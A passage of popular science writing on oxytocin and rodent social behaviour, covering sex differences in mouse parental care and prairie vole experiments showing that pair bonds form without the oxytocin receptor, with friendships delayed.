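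Sun's team also found that silencing cells that produce the hormone oxytocin made mice tend their companions less. This identifies part of the mechanism, but it does not show whether the mice act from a wish to help or a wish for company, because oxytocin affects both.

### When the lower-level description fails

Male mice depend on oxytocin for parental care much more than females do. According to Miyamichi, females that lack oxytocin or its receptor, the molecule through which cells respond to it, still look after pups nearly normally unless food is scarce or stress is high, though they need the hormone to release milk. When researchers removed the gene for oxytocin from one part of the hypothalamus, fathers collected fewer pups and spent less time caring for them. It is true that mice of both sexes care for their young, but the popular chemical explanation, that oxytocin produces this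 care, would mislead us about the females.

Prairie voles provided the best-known evidence for oxytocin's role in attachment. These small North American rodents form lasting pairs, and a paired vole prefers to huddle with its partner rather than a stranger. In earlier experiments, drugs that block the oxytocin receptor prevented voles from forming this preference, and many scientists concluded that pair bonds depend on the receptor.

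Kristen Berendzen and colleagues tested this in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (2023) by using gene editing to breed voles without a working receptor. Both males and females still came to prefer their partners. The females gave birth and nursed their young, although fewer of the pups survived to weaning.

Both kinds of experiment may be sound. A drug suddenly blocks the receptor in an adult whose brain developed relying on it, whereas a vole that never had the receptor may develop another way to form the same bond. The drugs may also have affected other receptors, such as those for the similar hormone vasopressin. Either way, someone who knew only that these voles lacked the receptor would have wrongly predicted that they would not form pairs, even though their species alone was enough to predict that they would.

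The receptor does have some effect, however. In 2025, Annaliese Beery's group reported that voles without it were slower to form friendships with voles of the same sex. Normal voles came to prefer a familiar companion after about a day together, while those without the receptor took up to a week. An observer who first tested them after a week would have missed the delay.
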